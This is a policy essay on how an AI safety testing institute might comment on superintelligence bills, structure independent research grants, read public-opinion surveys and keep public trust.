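A testing body can offer technical comments on a bill without supporting it, and ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* needs some. The bill defines superintelligence as any AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or get round the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police. Nobody can test for this directly, so the draft also restricts "precursor skills", such as hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology. A material improvement in one of these would count towards proving recklessness, and anyone convicted of developing superintelligence could face life imprisonment.

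The institute already measures several of these skills, so prosecutors would want its staff as witnesses. A skill counts only if the model can exercise it "independently", which includes cases where people merely carry out the model's instructions. For Model X, a court might have to use the institute's transcripts to decide whether the novices were directing the work or following the model's instructions. Developers would hesitate to hand over such transcripts voluntarily.

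The ban would also bind the Crown, meaning the government. Testers often attach software tools to a model to draw out its full hacking ability, and a lawyer reading the ban literally might ask whether this improves a precursor skill. The institute could properly ask for an explicit exemption.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an American bill from Sanders and Casar introduced on 3 September, raises a different measurement problem. It would cover systems that match human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and would pause advanced development until a new federal agency had rules in place. Whether a system qualified would depend heavily on which tasks the testers chose, and some existing models might already qualify under a loose reading. A publicly funded safety body can explain this to legislators whether or not it supports the bill.

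### Paying for outside researchers

Grants can create experts who know enough to contradict the body that funds them, but those experts may be reluctant to do so. The UK institute has run two main grant programmes. Its Systemic Safety Grants, announced in 2024 with £8.5 million, pay for research on how society can withstand AI's risks, and the first round offered up to £200,000 a project. The Alignment Project, which began in 2025, pays for research on keeping AI systems under human control. Lloyd told the Lords that it was a consortium distributing £15 million. Its first backers included Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business, a problem for anyone who shares AI Now's view that industry should keep its distance.

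Lloyd did not tell peers what grant holders may publish without permission, and ministers have mostly described the programmes' subjects and funding. The grant conditions matter more than the amounts, because a university researcher who needs a sponsor's approval to publish is closer to a contractor than to an independent voice.

Research on other fields gives some reassurance that public funding need not silence the groups that receive it. *Does Government Funding Suppress Nonprofits' Political Activity?* (2004), by Mark Chaves, Laura Stephens and Joseph Galaskiewicz, found that American charities and congregations with public money were no less politically active than others, and sometimes more so. Perhaps active groups are also better at winning grants. *Evaluation under Contract* (2014), the LSE GV314 Group's survey of British academics who had done commissioned research for government,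 found that officials had most influence at the start, when they decided what to study and how, and less over the conclusions.

If the same holds for AI, a grant programme is more likely to leave some questions unstudied than to make researchers lie. The Alignment Project funds work on whether models obey people, but it is unlikely to fund a study of whether the institute's own tests are any good. So a body should let a research council choose some of the topics and all of the grant recipients. It should put developers' contributions into a common fund, give developers no say over projects, and pay for several years at a time. Grant holders should be free to publish after a short check for dangerous details, and to criticise the body and the government. The 2016 dispute over lobbying clauses showed how easily vague wording can scare researchers out of talking to officials.

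The institute would do well to set aside a small share of its grant money, perhaps a tenth, for people who want to repeat its tests and look for mistakes. After five years the director should be able to name a grant holder who has embarrassed the institute. If there is none, the programme has probably been funding what Wyn Grant called "prisoner groups", which depend too much on government to break away from it.

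### What the public thinks

Campaigners and ministers both claim public support, often on weak evidence. In December 2026 Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, said that four in five Americans want to keep AI safety rules even if this slows development, and that 67% think AI is advancing too quickly while 2% think it is too slow. He didn't say who was surveyed or how the questions were worded. The first figure closely matches a result from a survey that Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, ran in spring 2025, before most of the events that now dominate the debate. The fullest British survey, by the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes, is even older.

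| Source | Sample | What people answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiblin, December 2026 | Not given | Whether AI is advancing too quickly or too slowly | 67% too quickly, 2% too slowly |
| Gallup and SCSP, spring 2025 | 3,128 US adults | Whether to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if development slows, or develop as fast as possible with fewer rules | 80% keep the rules, 9% go as fast as possible |
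| Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes, late 2024 | 3,513 UK residents | Whether government or regulators should be able to stop the use of an AI product that risks serious harm | 88% thought this important |

Some of the wording favours caution, since few people will tell an interviewer that officials should be unable to stop something seriously harmful. The Gallup question is better because it includes a trade-off, though not the size of it. Neither question is about banning superintelligence, so neither can be used as evidence of public support for the bill.

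Gallup also asked who should test AI systems for safety. Independent experts were the most popular choice, at 72%, well ahead of the government and the companies. This is awkward for a testing body inside a ministry, which has experts but is only partly independent. People might see it as either independent experts or the government.

None of these questions mentions a safety body, and there seems to be no published survey on whether people have heard of the UK institute or the US centre, or trust them. Kyle's claim that the new name matched public expectations was therefore hard to check. A body could find out cheaply by adding two questions to an existing survey each year, on whether people have heard of it and whom they would believe if it and a developer disagreed about a model. It should commit in advance to publishing the answers.

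### Keeping trust

The body should consult first on what to test, because critics feel most excluded from that choice. Once a year it can publish a list of possible subjects with the staff time each would need, invite comments, and explain what it chose and rejected. This would narrow some disputes. For instance, voice-cloning fraud was one of the Ada Lovelace Institute's examples in 2024, and fraud is still within the UK institute's remit. For the subjects it rejects, the body should name the regulator or research group that covers them, or say that nobody does.

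The body should publish negative results as prominently as alarming ones. If a new version of Model X gives novices no measurable help, the body should say so and state the size of effect the trial could have missed. Announcing each study before it starts would stop anyone, including the body itself, from quietly dropping dull results. Campaigners may dislike some of these findings, and companies will quote them, but if the body publishes only dangers, people can't tell a safe model from an untested one.

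When critics make a serious argument about its methods, the body should answer in public within a few weeks and say what it will change. A private meeting with the critic is not enough, because other readers would not learn whether the criticism was right. The body should also publicly correct friendly campaign groups that overstate a result. It should publish a list of its meetings with critics and campaign groups, along with its meetings with developers.

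Safety bodies should watch for signs that these relationships are going wrong. One campaign group may start to receive findings before the others, or grant holders may ask whether they are allowed to speak to a journalist. Staff may start to dismiss a whole group of critics as unserious and stop reading their work.

People also need to know what the body is not allowed to say, or they will read its silence as an opinion. Its website and every report could carry a short notice: "We are part of the Cabinet Office. We may publish test results if ministers authorise it. We may not say whether Parliament should pass a particular bill, and our silence about a bill does not mean that we support or oppose it."
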